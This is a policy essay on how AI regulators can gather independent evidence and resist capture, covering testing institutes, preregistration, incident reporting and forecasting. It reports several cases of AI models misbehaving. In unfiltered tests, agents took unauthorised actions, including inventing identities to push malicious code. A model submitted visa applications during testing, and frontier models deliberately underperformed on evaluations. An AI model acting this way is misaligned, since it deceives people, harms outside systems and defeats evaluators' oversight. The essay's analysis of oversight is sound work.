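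The two explanations of Amodei's motives lead to different predictions about which provisions Anthropic would support in a law. A company that wanted a barrier to entry would resist exemptions for small rivals, or ask for duties that only a large legal department could manage. A company that mainly feared a catastrophe would accept exemptions for models that pose little danger and support costly duties on itself. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits the second pattern better, although the law required little that Anthropic was not already doing.

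## Ways to give regulators evidence of their own

When the US government withdrew Anthropic's models in June 2026, Amazon supplied the public evidence that they were dangerous and Anthropic supplied the evidence that they were not. Officials depend less on whichever company reaches them first when they have their own findings. They can get these by testing products themselves, making firms report every result, having a third party investigate accidents, or paying critics to argue with the industry.

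### Testing by invitation

The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, get models because developers agree to supply them. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions.

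Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so testers can also measure what the models can do when safeguards don't block them. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the institute's testers private tools and details of how the safeguards work.

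The institutes can run tests of their own design. One British test simulates a 32-step attack on a computer network, and Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. A company cannot hide a bad result when the government runs the test, but it can still decide which model to hand over, when, and for how long.

The right to publish is less clear. The British institute published its evaluation of Mythos Preview in April 2026. NIST's announcement mentions sharing information and improving products but not a right to publish. Congress began asking in August why the US centre had stopped releasing its reports, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

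*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models reached the public. The most persuasive evidence of the institute's candour is a report that embarrassed both the developers and the institute. In July 2026 it ran 122 cyber tests with internet access and without the developers' filters. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent invented online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project.

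Testing of this kind is expensive. The British institute warned that policymakers may underestimate a model's hacking ability if testers give it too little computing power (*AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, MLex, 2026). The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

### Access that a company can withdraw

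A tester that depends on goodwill may soften its findings to keep it. In the earlier example, a clean test result lowered officials' estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 2.3%. If the tester reported one alarm in four as clean, a clean report should lower the estimate only to 4.4%, but officials who did not know about the softening would still lower it to 2.3%. If officials allow for the softening, such a tester is still more useful than none, because without a test their estimate would have stayed at 10%.

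On 1 September 2026, a few weeks after the report on the July tests, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the British institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the *Financial Times*' finding that this was the first time this had happened with a major model, and that comparable US organisations did get access. The company gave no public reason. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions the critical report but does not claim that it caused the decision.

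OpenAI also had a motive to punish the institute, though a weaker one, but at about the same time it let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. Politics may be the better explanation. Later that month the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from the British until US officials had reviewed them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request came after the decision on Mythos 5.1, so it cannot settle whether politics explains that decision. By 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was saying that the institute would keep its early access (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

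Defenders of the voluntary arrangement reply that companies show more to bodies that cannot punish them. Events in spring 2026 offer some support for this. The British institute tested Mythos Preview, while the European Commission, which regulates general-purpose models, spent weeks asking for access without getting it (The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). But OpenAI gave its own hacking model to the Commission's AI Office in the same period, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, which cannot penalise AI developers either, did not begin testing a Mythos model until September. The skill of the British institute's staff may be as good an explanation for its access as its lack of powers.

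The EU has chosen compulsion as a fallback. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) explains that under the AI Act, the AI Office may test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order a company to take a model off the market. Narayan has not ruled out a British law. A developer under a legal duty could not refuse, but it could still be unhelpful about private tools. The duty would also do little if a foreign government told the developer to wait.

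A government can also put pressure on its testers. The US centre has had no permanent head since the summer and has changed its name again. According to the Associated Press, its staff were recently asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that officials there could tone down findings to suit the industry, while others expect the arrangement to bring the centre more money.

The classified hacking test has a related weakness, because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, check the assessments. That would catch some errors without making anything secret public. Public scrutiny is unlikely to catch the rest, because in November the administration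 refused to release key documents about its testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

### Registering tests before running them

AI companies still run most of the tests on their own systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on company tests or on assessors the companies choose. A regulator could make these results more trustworthy by requiring firms to register each test before running it and to report every outcome. The firm would state in advance which version of the model it will test, how many attempts it will make and what counts as a pass. If a firm passed three tests out of five, the regulator would then know about all five.

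Antidepressant trials show how much this information can matter. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the US Food and Drug Administration's files on 74 trials with what appeared in journals. Companies had to send the agency all their results, and it judged 38 of the trials positive. Journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they published three as negative and 11 as though they had succeeded, and 22 never appeared. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had worked, when the agency knew that only about half had.

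Registration became common after 2005, when leading medical journals stopped accepting trials that researchers had not registered at the start. In 2007 Congress required the sponsors of many trials to post their results publicly, normally within a year of completion.

| What researchers compared | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Negative antidepressant trials that journals reported accurately (Turner and colleagues, 2022) | 11% | 47% |
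| Large US-funded heart trials that found a significant benefit (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

The antidepressant comparison is between drugs approved up to 2002 and those approved from 2008 to 2013. The heart trials are split at 2000, when the federal registry opened. Neither comparison proves that registration caused the improvement, because medical research changed in other ways too. The fall in successful heart trials is what we would expect if researchers had previously chosen which outcome to emphasise after seeing the data, but treatments that improve on good existing care have also become harder to find.

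Rules achieved less when nobody enforced them. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under the US law. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and 64% had results posted at all. The government could have fined sponsors thousands of dollars a day for missing the deadline but had not fined anyone. Companies complied more often than universities, perhaps because they had more compliance staff and more to lose. Even registered trials can mislead if nobody compares the registry entry with the final paper. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for 67 trials in five leading journals. In 58 of them, the paper had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so, to a degree that needed correcting.

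No comparable public register exists for AI. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments, and the EU's code of practice asks developers to send the AI Office a report before releasing a model. Neither requires a developer to announce its tests in advance. Paskov and colleagues recommend standards for much of what a registry entry would contain, including sample sizes, statistical methods and test conditions. They cite evidence that a model's score can vary each time the same test is run, so a developer that can choose which run to report can get a better result without changing the questions.

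The strongest practical objection is that developers test a model constantly while they train it, so registering every experiment would subject the regulator to the information overload that Wagner described. A narrower duty could cover only the tests that a company uses to support a safety claim, along with all its earlier runs of those tests on the same model. Some secrecy would also be necessary, because published test questions could end up in training data and detailed results about biological weapons could help an attacker. A company could deposit such material with the regulator and publish it later or not at all.

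Registration cannot make a poor test informative. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta, which tested whether its model Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests but did not test it with its safeguards removed, although users can remove them cheaply. A regulator with a complete record of those tests would still have learned little about the danger of the model without safeguards.

### Separating the investigator from the regulator

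The US Federal Aviation Administration writes safety rules and certifies aircraft, so it has a reason to blame the pilot when a design it approved may have caused a crash. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 and made it fully independent of the transport department in 1975, so that investigators could criticise the department and its agencies. The board publishes what it thinks caused an accident and recommends improvements, but it cannot fine anyone or change a rule. The transport secretary has 90 days to reply to its recommendations, which makes its findings awkward to ignore.

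Manufacturers and airlines send engineers to help the board gather facts, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. The engineers take no part in the board's analysis, so the board gets the companies' knowledge without letting them write its conclusions.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer does much of the regulator's work. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

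US law lets the FAA delegate certification tasks to employees of the manufacturer, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays them. Several inquiries examined how this had worked:

- A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.
- The transport department's inspector general found that Boeing made the software much more powerful during development. Some FAA flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers did not.
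- A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, with a result the pilot called catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and its safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.
- The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees doing the FAA's work who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

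This was selective disclosure backed by the FAA's own authority, but the FAA also failed to use what some of its staff knew. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while it waited for the fix. With better evidence, the FAA had raised its assessment of the risk, but its stance was still not strict enough.

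The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Flying had also become much safer during decades of delegation, so the practice does not always fail. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and made manufacturers disclose more about systems like MCAS. A government that lets AI developers certify their own models likewise needs enough experts to notice when the evidence is incomplete.

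### Who must report AI incidents

Investigators also need to hear about near misses. In the 1970s pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA because it could punish them. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead and removed the names. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. AI laws mostly require companies to report directly to the government.

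| Source of the duty | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |
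| White House statement of October 2026 | All AI companies | Immediately |

The White House issued its statement after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing, one in May and 19 in August. The company discovered incidents of this kind in late September and contacted the department on 8 October. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, quote officials as calling notification "not optional", but the statement named no penalty for companies that fail to notify. A press statement is a weak basis for a legal duty, but the government has already made one developer withdraw its models, so it has other ways to apply pressure.

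California's definition of an incident mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a false visa application. A narrow definition spares the state thousands of trivial reports, but it also leaves out many near misses of the kind people in aviation learned from.

A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, whatever its duties. Anthropic took weeks to find the August applications, and OpenAI's engineers saw suspicious traffic in May 2026 but did not understand it until July. An outside investigator with access to the logs might have found these incidents sooner or found others. None of the duties in the table creates such an investigator, so the company still investigates its own model and decides how to describe the cause.

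### Paying somebody to disagree

Even a complete file is of little use unless someone who reads it is willing to challenge the company. In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving this role to a public-interest group, an idea they called tripartism and developed in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The law would give the group all the information the regulator has, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with a firm, and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

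They argue that a close relationship between a firm and its regulator has benefits. A firm that expects fair treatment may admit problems, and a regulator that trusts the firm can overlook trivial breaches and spend its time on serious ones. But the same trust can lead an official to overlook a serious breach. A group that has seen the file can expose the official or sue the firm directly, so neither the official nor the firm gains much from a private bargain.

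The best evidence comes from US utility regulation, where many states pay for an office that represents consumers when companies ask to raise their prices. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) found that regulators allowed electricity companies lower returns in states with such an office. Littlechild (2009) found that in Florida, settlements involving the consumer advocate accounted for well under half of the reviews but about three-quarters of the value of price reductions. States that create these offices may already have been tougher on utilities, so the comparison between states overstates the offices' effect if it does not fully allow for that. Lower prices are also easier to recognise as a public benefit than a correct estimate of a rare danger.

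California instead lets independent groups recover their costs from utility customers if the regulator decides that they contributed substantially to its decision. This pays for expertise that donations might not cover and discourages empty objections, but it also lets the regulator decide which of its critics get paid.

Experience in finance suggests that consumer representatives achieve less when they have a seat but no power. The UK's Financial Services Consumer Panel told the FCA that the regulator had not addressed its own reasons for banning crypto notes, but the FCA readmitted them anyway. US insurance regulators also have consumer representatives, in a programme that Daniel Schwarcz examines in Carpenter and Moss's book. The regulators' national association selects these representatives, so it could avoid choosing its harshest critics.

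Companies can capture the group too, with donations or jobs. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the position contestable, so that a rival can replace a group that has become too friendly with companies. But competition may give groups a reason to exaggerate the danger, because they need members and donors, and this could push a regulator into drift just as a company can. The arrangement works best if the regulator treats the group's objections as claims to check, and if opponents of strict rules can check them too.

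The EU's AI Act provides for an advisory forum that includes civil society, and for a scientific panel of independent experts who can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The forum can give advice but has no right to join negotiations with a developer or to see the developer's confidential tests. Giving it those rights would mean trusting campaigners with trade secrets and possibly instructions for serious attacks. A government could limit that risk by letting each civil society group nominate a few technical experts, vetting them for security, and paying them from a levy on developers that the developers do not control.

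## Ways to govern how officials revise their judgements

An agency that runs its own tests and sees every result can still misjudge what the results mean, or gradually come to interpret them as the industry does. Some reforms therefore address how officials make judgements, for instance by requiring them to record how likely they think a harm is before anyone knows the outcome.

### Scoring officials' forecasts

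Under a system of recorded forecasts, officials give probabilities for events that will either happen or not within a year or two, such as the theft of a model from a developer, and their forecasts are scored afterwards. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An official who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49.

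The Brier score rewards honesty. If an official believes the probability is p but writes down q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part depends only on how uncertain the event is, and the second is the penalty for misstating a belief. An official who thinks a theft is 30% likely but reports 10% to please a minister should expect to score 0.25 instead of 0.21. That 0.04 penalty is small next to a promotion or a well-paid job, so scoring is more useful for noticing bias than for deterring it.

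Between June and October 2022, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction, made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so a regulator may not need to recruit its forecasters from the industry it oversees.

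*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Comparing officials' judgements with those of outside forecasters will not reveal an error they share.

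Such comparisons work best when the same people answer repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one conducted in 2023. This shift doesn't establish whether researchers had learned from AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids part of this problem by surveying the same group of experts roughly every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first time the panel returned to a question from its 2025 surveys.

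A regulator could ask its own officials the same questions as LEAP's expert panel, on the same dates. If the officials became less worried while the panel did not, the agency would have to explain the difference. The comparison should exclude the panel's industry members, who were 57 of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). An agency can also correct for a bias once it has measured it. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group of political scientists who monitor US democracy, adjusts its experts' forecasts for their measured pessimism.

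The main drawback of having officials record forecasts is the time it takes. AI could provide a second forecast with little extra work, since the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) found that the best AI programs nearly matched professional forecasters in a tournament early that year. However, a company's own model is a poor choice for assessing that company's risks. Officials may also refuse to write down a 2% chance of catastrophe if the figure could appear in a newspaper the next day. An agency could reduce this fear by publishing forecasts after a delay, but outsiders would then be slower to notice when a forecast changed.

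### Why scoring fails for rare disasters

Suppose the true chance of an AI disaster is 1% a year. One official estimates 1% and a colleague estimates 0.1%. The colleague gets the better score in every year without a disaster. Even with the most efficient statistical comparison, it would take more than 200 years on average for the record to favour the right official by 20 to 1.

Officials can forecast earlier events that bear on the risk of an AI disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or one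 percentage point.

A good record on near-term questions is therefore weak evidence that an official is right about catastrophe. Researchers do not yet know whether people whose predictions are accurate over five to eight years view existential risk differently from everyone else.

### Saying in advance what would change a rule

An agency can also announce, before the evidence arrives, which findings would make it tighten or loosen a rule. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI developers must give security firms a new model 30 days before releasing it to the public, so that the firms can find and fix software flaws. Government testers run each model 60 times against a simulated company network that the developer has never seen. They remove the model's safeguards and always use the same amount of computing power. The agency publishes this table beforehand:

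| Successful attacks in 60 attempts | What the agency says it will do |
|---|---|
| None | Consider shortening the wait |
| 1 to 5 | Keep the 30 days |
| 6 or more | Lengthen the wait to 60 days |

A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would have less than a 5% chance of failing all 60, so zero successes would be good evidence that this kind of attack posed little danger.

Suppose the next model succeeds four times in 60 and the agency abolishes the wait anyway, saying the industry has matured. Outsiders can see, without forming an opinion about hacking, that the result did not meet the agency's standard for loosening the rule. Without the table, the agency could have called this result reassuring. The FCA had that freedom with crypto notes because it had not specified what evidence would justify lifting its ban.

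The table would not show why the agency loosened the rule. Companies may have influenced the agency or a minister may have ordered the change, but the agency may also have had a good reason it had not foreseen, such as better defences against hacking. An agency should therefore be able to depart from its threshold if it explains why. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* recommends this kind of "guided discretion", which bank regulators already use. They watch a public indicator of excessive lending and have to explain their decisions in relation to it, but they still make the final decision.

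Agencies would need to choose thresholds early. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that most experts did not expect AI to match a team of virologists at solving laboratory problems before 2030, but AI did so in early 2025. An agency that had waited until the threshold seemed close would have had to choose it after seeing the result, while companies argued over where to set it.

### When firms learn the threshold

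Once a threshold is public, firms have a reason to stay on the right side of it without becoming safer. Banks must hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, which are their loans and investments weighted by risk. Some banks are allowed to estimate those risks with their own models, and banks have chosen assumptions that make the total look small. The latest international rules limit this by requiring a bank to use a total of at least 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives £100 billion and the bank's model gives £50 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion.

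*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a similar floor for AI. Trained evaluators would score each model with a standard guide, and the company would publish its own score alongside theirs. The paper also argues that moving thresholds are harder to game than fixed ones, because a company cannot plan its releases around them.

But a moving threshold can become looser without anyone deciding to change it. The paper's main measure multiplies a model's training computation by its autonomy and its reach, and it scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry so far. If a rival released a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, the current leader's score would halve even though that model had not changed. A regulator that wants to expose unjustified changes should measure danger in absolute terms, such as completed attacks, and should date and explain every change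 to the threshold.

AI models can also distort the results. The paper cites experiments in which frontier models deliberately performed badly on tests they recognised, so a low score may not mean low ability. It also anticipates the criticism that its scores are "estimates layered on estimates" and could give false assurance. In response, it proposes trying the scores in exercises before relying on them.

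### A review that made the FCA stricter

Thresholds cover only the dangers an agency has already thought of. The agency may notice others in a scheduled review, when it re-examines a whole set of rules on a date set in advance. The FCA took this approach with peer-to-peer lending, in which websites let people lend money directly to individuals or businesses. When it began regulating these websites in April 2014, it kept the rules fairly light so that the new market could grow, and it promised a full review in 2016.

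In its interim *A review of the regulatory regime for crowdfunding* (2015), the FCA saw no need to tighten or loosen the rules. Lending through crowdfunding websites had almost tripled in a year, to nearly £1.3 billion, and fewer than 1% of personal loans had defaulted. FCA staff had visited five firms and found the results encouraging. The trade body UKCFA welcomed the decision in its *UK Crowdfunding Association response to the FCA review* (2015). A critic could have suspected that the visits had made the FCA too trusting.

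The FCA stated one condition for stricter treatment. If the risks to lenders came to resemble those of buying unlisted shares online, it would consider applying the marketing limits that already covered such shares. It gave no figure, so the condition was a loose version of an advance threshold.

By December 2016 the FCA had decided that investors needed more protection. It based this decision on its supervision of the websites, their applications for full licences and the responses to a public call for evidence. Lenders found it hard to judge the risks they were taking, and some firms had inadequate plans for collecting the remaining loans if they went out of business. The UKCFA (2016) replied that the FCA should enforce its existing rules better instead of writing new ones.

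The FCA's *Loan-based (‘peer-to-peer’) and investment-based crowdfunding platforms* (2018) explained that most of the websites, which had once simply introduced lenders to borrowers, now chose the loans themselves and advertised a target return. This made the product look like a savings account. In some cases lenders earned less than 3% while borrowers paid about 30%. Losses were still low, but the FCA pointed out that the industry had not yet been through a full economic cycle.

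In June 2019 the FCA (2019) barred new retail customers from putting more than 10% of their investable assets into peer-to-peer loans unless they had taken regulated advice. Lending platforms also had to check that customers without advice understood the product, and to plan better for their own failure.

This looks like regulatory learning. The FCA became more worried even though losses were low and the trade body opposed new rules, and it could point to a specific change in how the firms did business. It also treated a few good years as weak evidence about a recession, in line with Bayes' rule. Its concern was plausible, since Lendy, a website that arranged property loans, collapsed in May 2019, ten months after the FCA published its proposals.

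The review was slow, however. In 2014 the FCA had already checked websites and found some that presented lending as no riskier than saving. The agency planned to consult on new rules in early 2017 but did not do so until July 2018, partly because the industry kept changing during the review. The stricter rules took effect more than five and a half years after the original ones, and AI developers replace their models several times in such a period. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests reviewing its proposed AI reporting rules at least once a year and having an emergency procedure for new kinds of risk.

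### Rules that expire

A rule with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. If they cannot agree, the rule lapses, whereas a rule subject only to a scheduled review would stay in force. Those who want to keep the rule therefore have to persuade the others.

This matters most for rules against rare disasters. After ten years without a disaster, supporters of such a rule would have little evidence that it had worked, while companies could say exactly what it had cost them. Lawmakers could then let the rule lapse even though nobody had learned that it was unnecessary.

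A law can also lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. A US law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, while Congress was deadlocked over the budget. Congress revived it in November.

Sunset clauses are better suited to powers that a government might abuse. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that a government could use an AI safety regulator to spy on developers or punish those it dislikes, and recommends that legislators periodically decide whether to renew the regulator's powers. A sunset clause can also put the burden on a company that wants to keep an exemption from the rules. But this only works if the regulator is willing to let the exemption end, and Canadian regulators kept extending crypto platforms' exemptions.

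### Second assessors, career limits and contact logs

An agency could routinely have a second team, with no industry contact, assess each company from the same documents as the first. This would reveal any differences between their judgements, as alternating examiners did in bank supervision. But the second team would lack what the first learned from being close to the firm, which the bank studies suggest can be valuable. The harsher team may also not be right, so the two teams should have to explain their disagreement instead of settling on a midpoint.

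With only five to ten frontier developers, an agency could check every important assessment twice, but it might struggle to find enough experts. Private assessors could provide them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes licensed private bodies that compete to oversee developers. It acknowledges that some of their experts would probably come from the industry and might have a financial interest in it. Strict assessors could also lose customers if developers choose who assesses them, so the government should make the choice.

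Cooling-off periods delay officials' moves into the industry. Senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year after leaving the government before they can join a bank they recently examined. Such a rule would weaken the incentive that seems to have influenced patent examiners, but it would also deter some good candidates.

An AI agency could limit this drawback by barring departing staff only from joining developers they had assessed, and by paying them until the ban ended. If ten specialists left in a year and each received $200,000, the bill would be $2 million, which is trivial for a government but a fifth of the annual budget of CAISI, the US testing centre.

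Contact logs record which companies officials met, when they met and what they discussed. Since 2014, the European Commission has published details of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. A log takes little work to keep, though companies may become less candid or switch to informal conversations.

A log would be much more useful if officials also recorded a forecast before and after each meeting. Suppose that over 40 meetings their estimate of a danger fell by an average of two percentage points per meeting, with a standard deviation of six points. Chance alone would produce an average change at least that large only about 4% of the time. That would suggest the agency was not allowing for what companies usually say, though it would not prove drift.

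There is little direct evidence that any of these three reforms works. The bank studies compared examiners with one another but did not measure what happens when a government introduces a second assessor, a cooling-off period or a contact log. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* recommends cooling-off periods and the disclosure of private meetings but does not estimate the effect of either.

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*), argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and that existing proposals for preventing it are insufficient or underdeveloped. The lack of measured effects from such reforms supports that conclusion. But a reform that cannot prevent capture on its own may still correct one source of error, and a government can combine several reforms.

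### Which design addresses which failure

| Design | Failure it mainly addresses | Does it make political direction visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded forecasts | Familiarity | Yes, if a rule changes while the forecasts do not |
| Advance thresholds | Familiarity, and selective evidence if the agency sees every test | Yes, if leaders override a published threshold |
| Scheduled review | Familiarity, if the reviewers collect new evidence | Partly, if the agency publishes its findings |
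| Sunset clause | None of the others, but it stops a government from keeping a power by default | Partly, because lawmakers must decide whether to renew |
| Second assessor | Familiarity and career incentives | Yes, if both assessments are public |
| Cooling-off period | Career incentives | No |
| Contact log | Familiarity, and selective evidence if it lists the documents | Only if it covers ministers and their staff |

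None of these designs stops elected leaders from replacing the officials, ignoring the threshold or abolishing the scheme. Long-established financial rules are vulnerable to political direction too. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council decides which large firms outside banking need tougher supervision. It tightened its approach in 2023, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* notes that a 2026 proposal would partly reverse the change.

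A public record can still make it harder for leaders to present a political decision as a scientific one. If CAISI had published dated forecasts in June 2026, outsiders could have seen whether its estimate of the danger rose and fell within the 18 days that Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable.
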